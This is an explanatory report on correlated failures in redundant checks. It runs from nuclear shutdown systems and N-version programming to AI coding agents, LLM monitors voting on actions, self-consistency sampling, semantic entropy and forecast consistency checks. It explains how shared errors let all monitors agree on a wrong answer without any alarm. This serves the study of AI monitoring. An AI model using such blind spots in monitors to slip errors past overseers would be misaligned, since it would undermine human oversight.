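Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which two probabilities can be multiplied. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, so assessors did not expect it to be free of faults and required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so assessors might accept that it probably has no design faults that could ever stop it from working.

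Suppose assessors estimate that the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000 because of design faults, and that the secondary system has a 1% chance of containing a design fault. The probability that design faults make both systems fail on a given demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This assumes the worst case, in which a faulty secondary system fails whenever the primary does. Inputs that are hard for both systems don't invalidate the calculation, because whether the secondary system has a fault doesn't depend on the demand. Assessors must still estimate both numbers carefully, since one misunderstanding about the plant could make both too optimistic.

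A similar argument could apply to a rule-based program running beside an AI judge, but only for comparing fields such as account numbers. Developers may be able to show that the program almost certainly compares these fields correctly, but not that it recognises every fraud.

### Why pairwise figures are not enough

With three or more channels, how often each pair fails together does not determine how often all of them do. For example, suppose three monitors can only approve or block an action, each is wrong on 10% of cases, and each pair is wrong together on 3%. If all three are wrong on a share *t* of cases, then each pair is wrong without the third on 3% − *t*. That share cannot be negative, so *t* can be anything from 0 to 3%. The table compares the two extremes.

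| Share of cases | *t* = 0 | *t* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| All three monitors right | 79% | 76% |
| Exactly one wrong | 12% | 21% |
| Exactly two wrong | 9% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 3% |
| Majority vote wrong | 9% | 3% |
| Majority vote wrong and nobody dissents | 0% | 3% |
| Monitors disagree | 21% | 21% |

When *t* is 0, the majority vote is hardly better than a single monitor, but one monitor always disagrees when the vote is wrong. This could happen if each pair has its own shared cause of error, such as a document that only those two monitors read. When *t* is 3%, the vote is wrong only a third as often, but all three monitors agree whenever it is, so checking for disagreement can't detect those errors. This could happen if a single cause, such as a forged invoice, reaches all three monitors.

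At both extremes, the monitors disagree on 21% of cases, and each is the only one to differ on 7%. An operator who counts disagreements but does not know the right answers therefore cannot tell the two pools apart, even with unlimited data.

Detection depends on the *all-wrong rate*, the share of cases on which every channel is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models. On a set of mathematics problems, Chen found that the rate among 67 models was more than twice what pairwise figures predicted. Chen writes the all-wrong rate as β, but it is not the beta factor. For the two shutdown valves, the beta factor is 10% and the all-wrong rate is 0.11%.

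Monitors that can only approve or block agree whenever they are all wrong, so their all-wrong rate is also the rate of undetected errors. For models that write text or calculate numbers, the all-wrong rate can be higher than the undetected rate because, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, different wrong answers reveal the failure. If all the models are wrong on 3% of questions but give the same wrong answer on only 1%, a check for disagreement misses only the errors on that 1%.

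### What data do the calculations need?

Each calculation requires a different kind of evidence.

| Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Simple product | The failure rate of each channel |
| Beta factor | Records of failures, with a judgement on which ones had a shared cause |
| Alpha factors | The same records, with the number of components that failed in each event |
| Eckhardt and Lee's model | Results from many programs on the same inputs |
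| Littlewood and Miller's model | Results from many programs built with each method |
| Direct measurement of the all-wrong rate | Every channel's answers to the same questions, and the right answers |

Direct measurement needs the fewest assumptions, but it takes many cases because joint failures are rare. If all the channels are wrong together in 0.11% of cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a one-in-three chance of finding no joint failure at all. Finding ten would take about 9,000 cases on average. If the cases are frauds, and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it would take about nine million payments to supply 9,000 cases.

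A test without failures supports only a modest claim about a system's reliability. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Knowing that the system has two channels does not reduce the amount of testing needed, unless there is separate evidence about how their failures are related.

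Nuclear engineers have few complete joint failures to work with, even after pooling data from many plants. Ma and colleagues list 321 common-cause events in the US data for 1995 to 2005, but in only 32 of them did all the redundant components fail fully and at the same time. Analysts also have to decide which years to include. Shared failures became much less common during the 1980s and 1990s, so including older records would make current plants look worse than they are, but excluding them shrinks the sample. Classifying the failures also takes judgement, because two people can interpret the same report differently.

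*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* explains that, as a result, engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total but very little about how often it fails together with others. Once shared failures dominate, the total failure rate matters less than the rate of joint failures.

AI models are easier to test repeatedly than valves, but repetition does not replace a variety of cases. Tunctürk and colleagues made 270 calls to their models but used only nine substances. When they counted each call as separate evidence, the estimated failure rate was 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model and 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote. When they counted each substance once, the ranges widened to 0.4% to 33.5% and 4.8% to 40.7%. These wider ranges overlap so much that the test cannot show whether voting was better or worse than the best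 model alone.

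## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Separately written programs did not fail independently in the best-known test, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. N-version programming relies on such programs rarely failing on the same input, and some of its early users calculated reliability as if the failures were independent.

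Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking simulated radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether a group of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 results, including the intermediate ones, was wrong.

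The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are the programs' failure rates and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

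*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

Two or more programs then fail on the same input with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The 1,255 include cases in which the programs gave different wrong results, which a comparison could still have detected.

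Shared teaching at one university does not explain the result, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one California program on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another of them failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Faults confined to one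 program were more often slips, such as typing *i* for *j* when picking a coordinate from a list.

### The dispute over the 1986 result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had led the development of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students rejected the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process with too few acceptance tests and no strict rules for communication. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

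Knight and Leveson argue in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated, and a voter compares only their outputs. UCLA had not tested whether failures were independent, and the failure rates it had published for earlier experiments were much higher than those in the 1986 experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run the same analysis on 20 other programs and also rejected independence. Stricter procedures might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no measurements showing that they do.

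The two sides agreed more about specifications. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, warns that gaps and ambiguities in a specification can lead otherwise independent teams to make related mistakes, and advises specifying what a program must do but not how. Knight and Leveson complain that UCLA's own 64-page specification broke this rule by prescribing the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

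Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. Single programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one. Voting therefore prevented roughly 94% of failures but fell far short of what independence would predict. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on that prediction for an aircraft's critical systems. They also pointed out that almost nobody had checked whether spending the money for extra programs on testing or formal proof would have achieved more.

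### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Writing 27 programs is far less expensive now than it was in the 1980s. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to write, run and correct code. They used 23 agent and model configurations, each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

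More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs written in different languages or by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the programs that failed did so on two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

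Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions are hard but unambiguous, while two others are ambiguous because a programmer can measure an angle from either side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding, much like the cosines in the 1986 experiment.

Majority voting helped here too. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found a mean of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 per single program. Their published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs made the circle mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of the groups contain at least two of those programs, so this mistake alone would produce a mean of about 131 failures per group. It therefore accounts for almost every failure that remained after voting.

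| Source of failure | Mean failures, single program | Mean failures, voted group of three |
|---|---|---|
| The circle mistake | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Most of the remaining failures came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in its group could easily outvote it. Voting removed nearly all of the separate failures but only a sixth of the shared ones.

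A check that raises an alarm at any disagreement would do better than the vote. In about 27% of the groups, two programs have the circle mistake and the third does not, so the vote is wrong but the disagreement raises an alarm. In about 5%, all three have the mistake and no alarm sounds.

These figures come from one specification and one attempt per configuration, and another run would change them. The failure rate after voting depends almost entirely on how many of the 48 programs contain the circle mistake, and that number might be higher or lower in a different set.

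### Varying the model, the language and the prompt

Two studies from July 2026 tested which differences between AI-written programs make their failures less alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. One kind simply asked for a program, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for an unconventional solution.

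About two thirds of the pairs of faulty programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Voting among three programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with those possible if failures were independent. The table gives the share of the possible gain that groups of three achieved.

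| What varied | All three programs the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed a basic screening, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. When one model is clearly better, adding weaker ones to a vote may therefore not help.

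Programs that fail on different tests can still share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. The task was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, and these programs checked totals such as the grid's dimensions without checking how the values were arranged. Counting overlapping failures on a limited set of tests can miss such a shared flaw.

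In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. They compared programs written by 14 LLMs with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before LLMs were common. They measured how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. If single programs fail once in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, a pair would fail 100,000 times less often.

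On a task about the divisors of factorials, at that failure rate, pairs of human-written programs failed 212 times less often than single programs, and pairs of AI-written programs failed 119 times less often. Pairs with one program of each kind did best, failing 407 times less often, but the improvement would have been about 250 times larger if the two programs had failed independently.

Changing the programming language had a much larger effect than in Nogueira and colleagues' study, at least on one task. At the point where single programs fail once in 20,000 inputs, pairs of AI-written programs in C++ and Java failed 44,378 times less often than single programs. Pairs drawn from all the AI-written programs failed 4,790 times less often. The first figure exceeds even the factor of 20,000 expected if the programs failed independently. However, Almeida and colleagues warn that few faulty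 programs remain at such low failure rates, so one type of fault can distort the ratio. They dismiss a factor of 2.9 million, for human programs paired with those of weaker models, as deceptive, because the reliability of those pairs comes almost entirely from the human program.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made the failures of AI-written programs overlap less on two of the three tasks. It also reduced the number of usable programs, on one task from 3,723 to 1,964.

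### Two computations that shared a definition

In all these experiments, the programs shared a specification but little or no code. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a case in which two computations also shared their definitions. Rovai counted the disagreements between two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). A Python program calculated seven counts from the source files, and separate database queries recalculated them from a graph of more than two million linked facts. The system would report an error if the two results differed for any count.

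All seven pairs matched, and Rovai published the results. Three of the counts were wrong.

| What the system counted | Both computations | First correction | After checking objects' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in orbit according to only one catalogue | 932 | 261 | 220 |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 | 622 |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak does not mark as lost | 1,104 | 1,094 | 1,094 |

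The largest error came from how Rovai's code interpreted GCAT's status codes. It listed the codes that meant an object was gone and treated every other code as "in orbit". But a GCAT record describes one phase of an object's flight, and the status code gives the event that ended that phase. The GCAT record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft, for example, ends with its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its later landing. Both catalogues are right, but the system counted a contradiction. Docking and attachment codes alone produced 500 of the 932 supposed disagreements.

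The Python program and the program that built the graph for the database queries both imported this list of codes, so the two computations made the same mistake about every object. A rule that left unlisted codes undecided would have found 208 disagreements, all of them real.

The other two errors came from incomplete data. Rovai had never downloaded one of GCAT's files, which contained 278 of the "missing" objects, and had overlooked a CelesTrak field that marked ten of the objects as lost. Comparing the computations could not reveal these errors either, because both used the same data.

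Another check, a separate tool that validated the graph, returned 3,564 results, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. Rovai at first took this as confirmation, but the tool selected the same items from the same graph, so its total would have matched however wrong the counts were.

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, recommended a similar method in 1837. As Avizienis recounts, Babbage proposed arranging a formula in two different ways on two sets of punched cards and using the same constants with both. If the results agreed, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all". This is a good test of the cards, but it cannot detect a wrong constant, because both sets use it.

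### A correction that was also wrong

Rovai found the errors on a second pass through the data, made because the results felt thin. Reading GCAT's definitions reduced the count from 932 to 261. Rovai then built three checks against similar mistakes. One requires every status code to have an assigned meaning, another groups the unexplained disagreements so a person can look for patterns, and the third compares the files a source offers with the files the system has loaded.

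The corrected count was also wrong. Rovai had reclassified as destroyed the objects that exploded or collided, but under GCAT's definitions an object can survive a collision or continue as debris after an explosion. The system had never read the file of later events that records whether this happened. Both catalogues list the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which collided in 2009, as still in orbit. Of the 261 disagreements, 42 were false, and the system had missed one real one, so the correct count was 220.

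None of the new checks flagged this mistake. Every status code had a meaning, but two of the meanings were wrong. The check on files covered only the main catalogues, so it left out the file of later events. The grouped disagreements showed 44 exploded or collided objects that CelesTrak still listed as in orbit, but Rovai read the table as confirmation of the correction. A line-by-line reading of GCAT's definitions exposed the mistake. Even the figure of 220 may change, since another GCAT file gives 219.

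### Asking a model for an independent check

To test whether a language model would have avoided the original mistake, Rovai then gave three Claude models the defective code and asked them to write a second way of calculating the same count. Some prompts asked for an "independent" method, some prohibited sharing code, and some also included GCAT's definitions of the status codes.

Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 returned 932, as did 29 of the 30 written with the definitions in the prompt. One program's comments correctly explained the codes for explosions and collisions, but the program still grouped them the same way as the defective code. A reviewer reading such a program would see new names, a different structure and references to the documentation, and could easily take it for an independent check.

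Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the mistake. It stopped and listed the codes that nobody had assigned a meaning. Another stopped because of two undocumented codes, and the last returned zero because it misread the file.

The evidence covers only one data system, one family of mistakes and three models from one company, with five attempts for each combination of model and prompt. The models could not look anything up, and none received the file of later events. Each model also received the defective code before writing its own, so the test does not measure how often the models would make this mistake if given only the catalogues.

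### Errors of implementation and errors of meaning

An implementation error makes a program do something its author did not intend, such as reading the wrong coordinate. Programmers make many different errors like this, so comparing their programs usually finds them. In an error of meaning, the program does what its author intended, but the author has misunderstood the data, the specification or the subject. Comparing programs reveals this error only if the other program's author had a different understanding.

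Comparison therefore works less well the more widely people or models share the misunderstanding. If one of Ron and colleagues' programs has the circle mistake, a program chosen at random from the other 47 lacks it 64% of the time, and comparing the two can expose it. In Rovai's system, comparison had no chance of exposing the mistake because the computations used the same list of codes, and any further computations using that list would also have agreed.

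Comparing the programs also cannot reveal an error in the specification they all follow, and the experiments could not measure how common such errors are. Both the 1986 experiment and its repetition tested the programs against a reference program that followed the same specification. If the specification had given a wrong launch condition, a program that followed it would have counted as correct. The measured rates of shared failure therefore leave out some of the errors that every program would share.

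Shared misreadings also do not always occur when one AI system writes both a program and its tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, looked for them in three small web services and found none. The model's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests were incomplete, catching 85% of the faults the researchers planted in the services. The same model caught 95% when it started afresh, wrote tests from the specification before seeing the program, and added more afterwards. A model from another company also caught 85%, but the study tested only one pair of models, and this one may simply have been less capable.

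When it started from the specification alone, the model also reported at least one open question about the intended behaviour in 91% of runs, such as whether an empty payment identifier was valid. Sion and April had left that point open on purpose, and the tests the model wrote alongside its own program never revealed it. The person who wrote the specification can answer such a question, which comparing outputs cannot settle.

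## Can a model be checked against itself?

A developer with only one model can still build several channels from it. The model can answer the same question repeatedly, or answer different questions whose answers should be consistent. The developer can also compare what the model writes with what it does, or with readings of its internal activity. These checks catch many errors, but they miss any mistake the model makes in the same way in every channel.

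### Voting over repeated samples

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed *self-consistency*, in which a model works through a question several times and the developer keeps the most common final answer. Althoubi (2026) explains the rationale in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. An uncertain model should give different answers on different attempts, so agreement suggests that the answer is correct.

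The vote helps only if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time. If it gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer wins almost every vote over many samples. But if it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer wins almost every vote, and voting does worse than taking a single sample.

Voting among a model's own answers often lowers the chance of a correct answer on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions and found that voting did this on 57% of the questions for a Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the harm. *Decomposing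 Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that, for small versions of GPT-4.1, voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or did harm on hard ones.

### Semantic entropy

A vote ignores how widely the answers differ. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect errors, measures this spread and so serves as a residual. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The developer samples several answers and sorts them into groups by meaning, using a model that judges whether one statement implies another. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "The office is in Paris" implies "the office is in France", but the reverse is not true, so these answers go into separate groups. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

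*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times.

| Meaning | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings. It would be zero if all ten were Canberra or if all ten were Sydney.

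The method therefore suits errors that change from one sample to the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these errors, known as confabulations, as the subset of false statements that semantic entropy can detect. It also describes a version that needs less compute, in which a probe estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity. An accurate probe's estimate is also close to zero when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

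Repeated sampling can still be the best signal available. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple model that runs on users' devices. A classifier that used only features visible to users could not tell the model's confident errors from its correct answers. Comparing five samples was the only method that worked reliably on both factual questions and mathematics problems. Response length helped on mathematics problems but was no better than chance on factual questions.

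### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model repeats the same error. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first, and inconsistent otherwise.

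This test was run on nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A consistency check can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in 100 answers, and a larger model makes 10 of each. A check that catches every inconsistent error would catch 75% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the larger one's.

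Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each figure is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
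| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe, plus one of a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy scores low largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. The researchers selected errors whose answers did not vary, while some correct answers did vary, which can push the score below chance. The other detectors' results are more informative because the definition did not require their scores to fall. Even the probe did worse, which suggests that a self-consistent error resembles a correct answer inside the model as well as in its text.

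Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal state, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. Larger second models helped most. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used only the larger model's probe, so much of the gain may come from the second model knowing more. Models from different families also differ to some extent in the errors they repeat. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

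### Do newer models repeat their errors?

Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

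The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate overall but less consistent. It reached 80% agreement in 62% of tests and was wrong in 36% of those. Ding then tried three Claude models on 48 of the questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, reaching 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement. In both families, agreement was a weaker sign of correctness for the most consistent model than for the mid-sized one.

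Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so some of these errors may come from the test. Some of the agreement also reflects the order of the options, because a model that favours a certain position can give consistent answers regardless of their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is small and the uncertainty large.

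Agreement still predicted correctness to some degree for every model. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

Unlike Ding, Althoubi studied models trained to reason at length before answering. The two Qwen3 models tested can answer with or without such reasoning, so the two modes can be compared with the weights held fixed. Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For example, if three wrong answers are 12 and a fourth is 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%.

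Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%. This could be because the model solves the easier problems when it reasons, leaving harder ones on which errors are more alike. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two errors in each mode, with and without reasoning. The chance of a match still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

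With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct also fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. A consistency check therefore has fewer errors to find in a reasoning model, but two wrong answers from that model are more likely to match. Agreement remained a useful signal in both modes. For the smaller model, it scored 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without (0.5 is chance) on the question sets other than the 500 mathematics problems.

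Giving more weight to answers in which the model seems more confident was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set that Althoubi tried.

### Questions whose answers must fit together

Logical relations between different questions are the closest AI counterpart to the balance between flow meters in a plant. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to one, so the residual is

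*r* = P(event) + P(no event) − 1

A model that gives 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation has a residual of 0.1, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A model that answers 70% every time would look consistent in a vote over repeated samples, but it would fail this check because its two answers add up to 140%.

Fluri and colleagues tested four relations on forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Besides the negation rule, they checked whether forecasts stayed the same when a question was reworded, and whether predicted quantities such as sports records moved in only one direction over time. They also checked Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. The table shows how often violations of each relation exceeded 0.2. They calculated violations differently for each relation, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

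| Relation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 53% | 11% |
| Reworded questions | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Random variation explains only part of this. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many large differences as when they reworded it. Similar checks expose errors in systems that outperform people. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero sometimes changed its estimate of a player's chances, by up to 69 percentage points, when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board in ways that should make no difference.

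A simple residual treats all violations of the same size alike. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much a trader could gain by betting against inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation, a trader could sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents, with the correct ticket paying $1. The model would spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whatever happened.

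Paleka and colleagues used a market with a logarithmic pricing rule. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its negation, the trader's guaranteed profit is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

An inconsistency counted as a violation when *V* reached 0.01, which corresponds to forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 percentage points, but *V* is then about 0.057. The second pair is worse because it implies that the chance of the event not happening is both 1% and 11%.

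OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule by this measure in more than half of the cases. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. The negation check alone was a poor guide to accuracy, because its correlation with forecasting error was positive on one set of questions and negative on another.

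### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

Suppose a bridge reopened in March, but a model has read only an old notice saying it would stay closed until June. Asked in April, the model gives a 4% chance that the bridge reopens by 1 May, a 96% chance that it does not, and a 90% chance that it reopens by 1 July. The first two forecasts add up to 100%, and the later date has the higher probability, as it should. The first forecast is 96 percentage points too low and the second is 96 points too high, so the errors cancel in the sum and the residual is zero.

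A model can also pass consistency checks without any knowledge of the subject. Paleka and colleagues point out that forecasting 50% for everything satisfies the negation rule and several others. If each question has three possible answers, a model can be perfectly consistent by always giving each answer a 1/3 probability of being right and a 2/3 probability of being wrong.

For the same reason, making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to obey selected rules. It broke those rules less often, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had earlier prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 11% to 3%, while those on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%.

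Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why adjusting forecasts to make them consistent can make one of them less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. Setting both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the adjustment makes it worse.

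Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

| Adjustment | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities must sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten runs of each forecast | −6.6% | −42% |
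| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Using a language model without further training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Using a model trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the adjustments removed every violation, but one made the forecasts more accurate and the other made them less accurate. A monitor that received only the adjusted forecasts would find a residual of zero in both cases. The original forecasts are worth keeping because removing contradictions also removes the evidence that something was wrong.

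The residual can also depend on how a developer obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label applied and the other whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to one. Their sum was off by 0.29 on average when the researchers calculated them from the model's first word, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities, the sum was off by 0.06, still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

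Some models now nearly pass the simplest check. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. If models become coherent faster than they become accurate, a larger share of their errors will pass consistency checks.

More consistent models can be more prone to certain mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for scores on standard tests. One plausible reason is that a consistent model with a mistaken concept applies it everywhere.

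### Comparing reasoning with actions and internal activity

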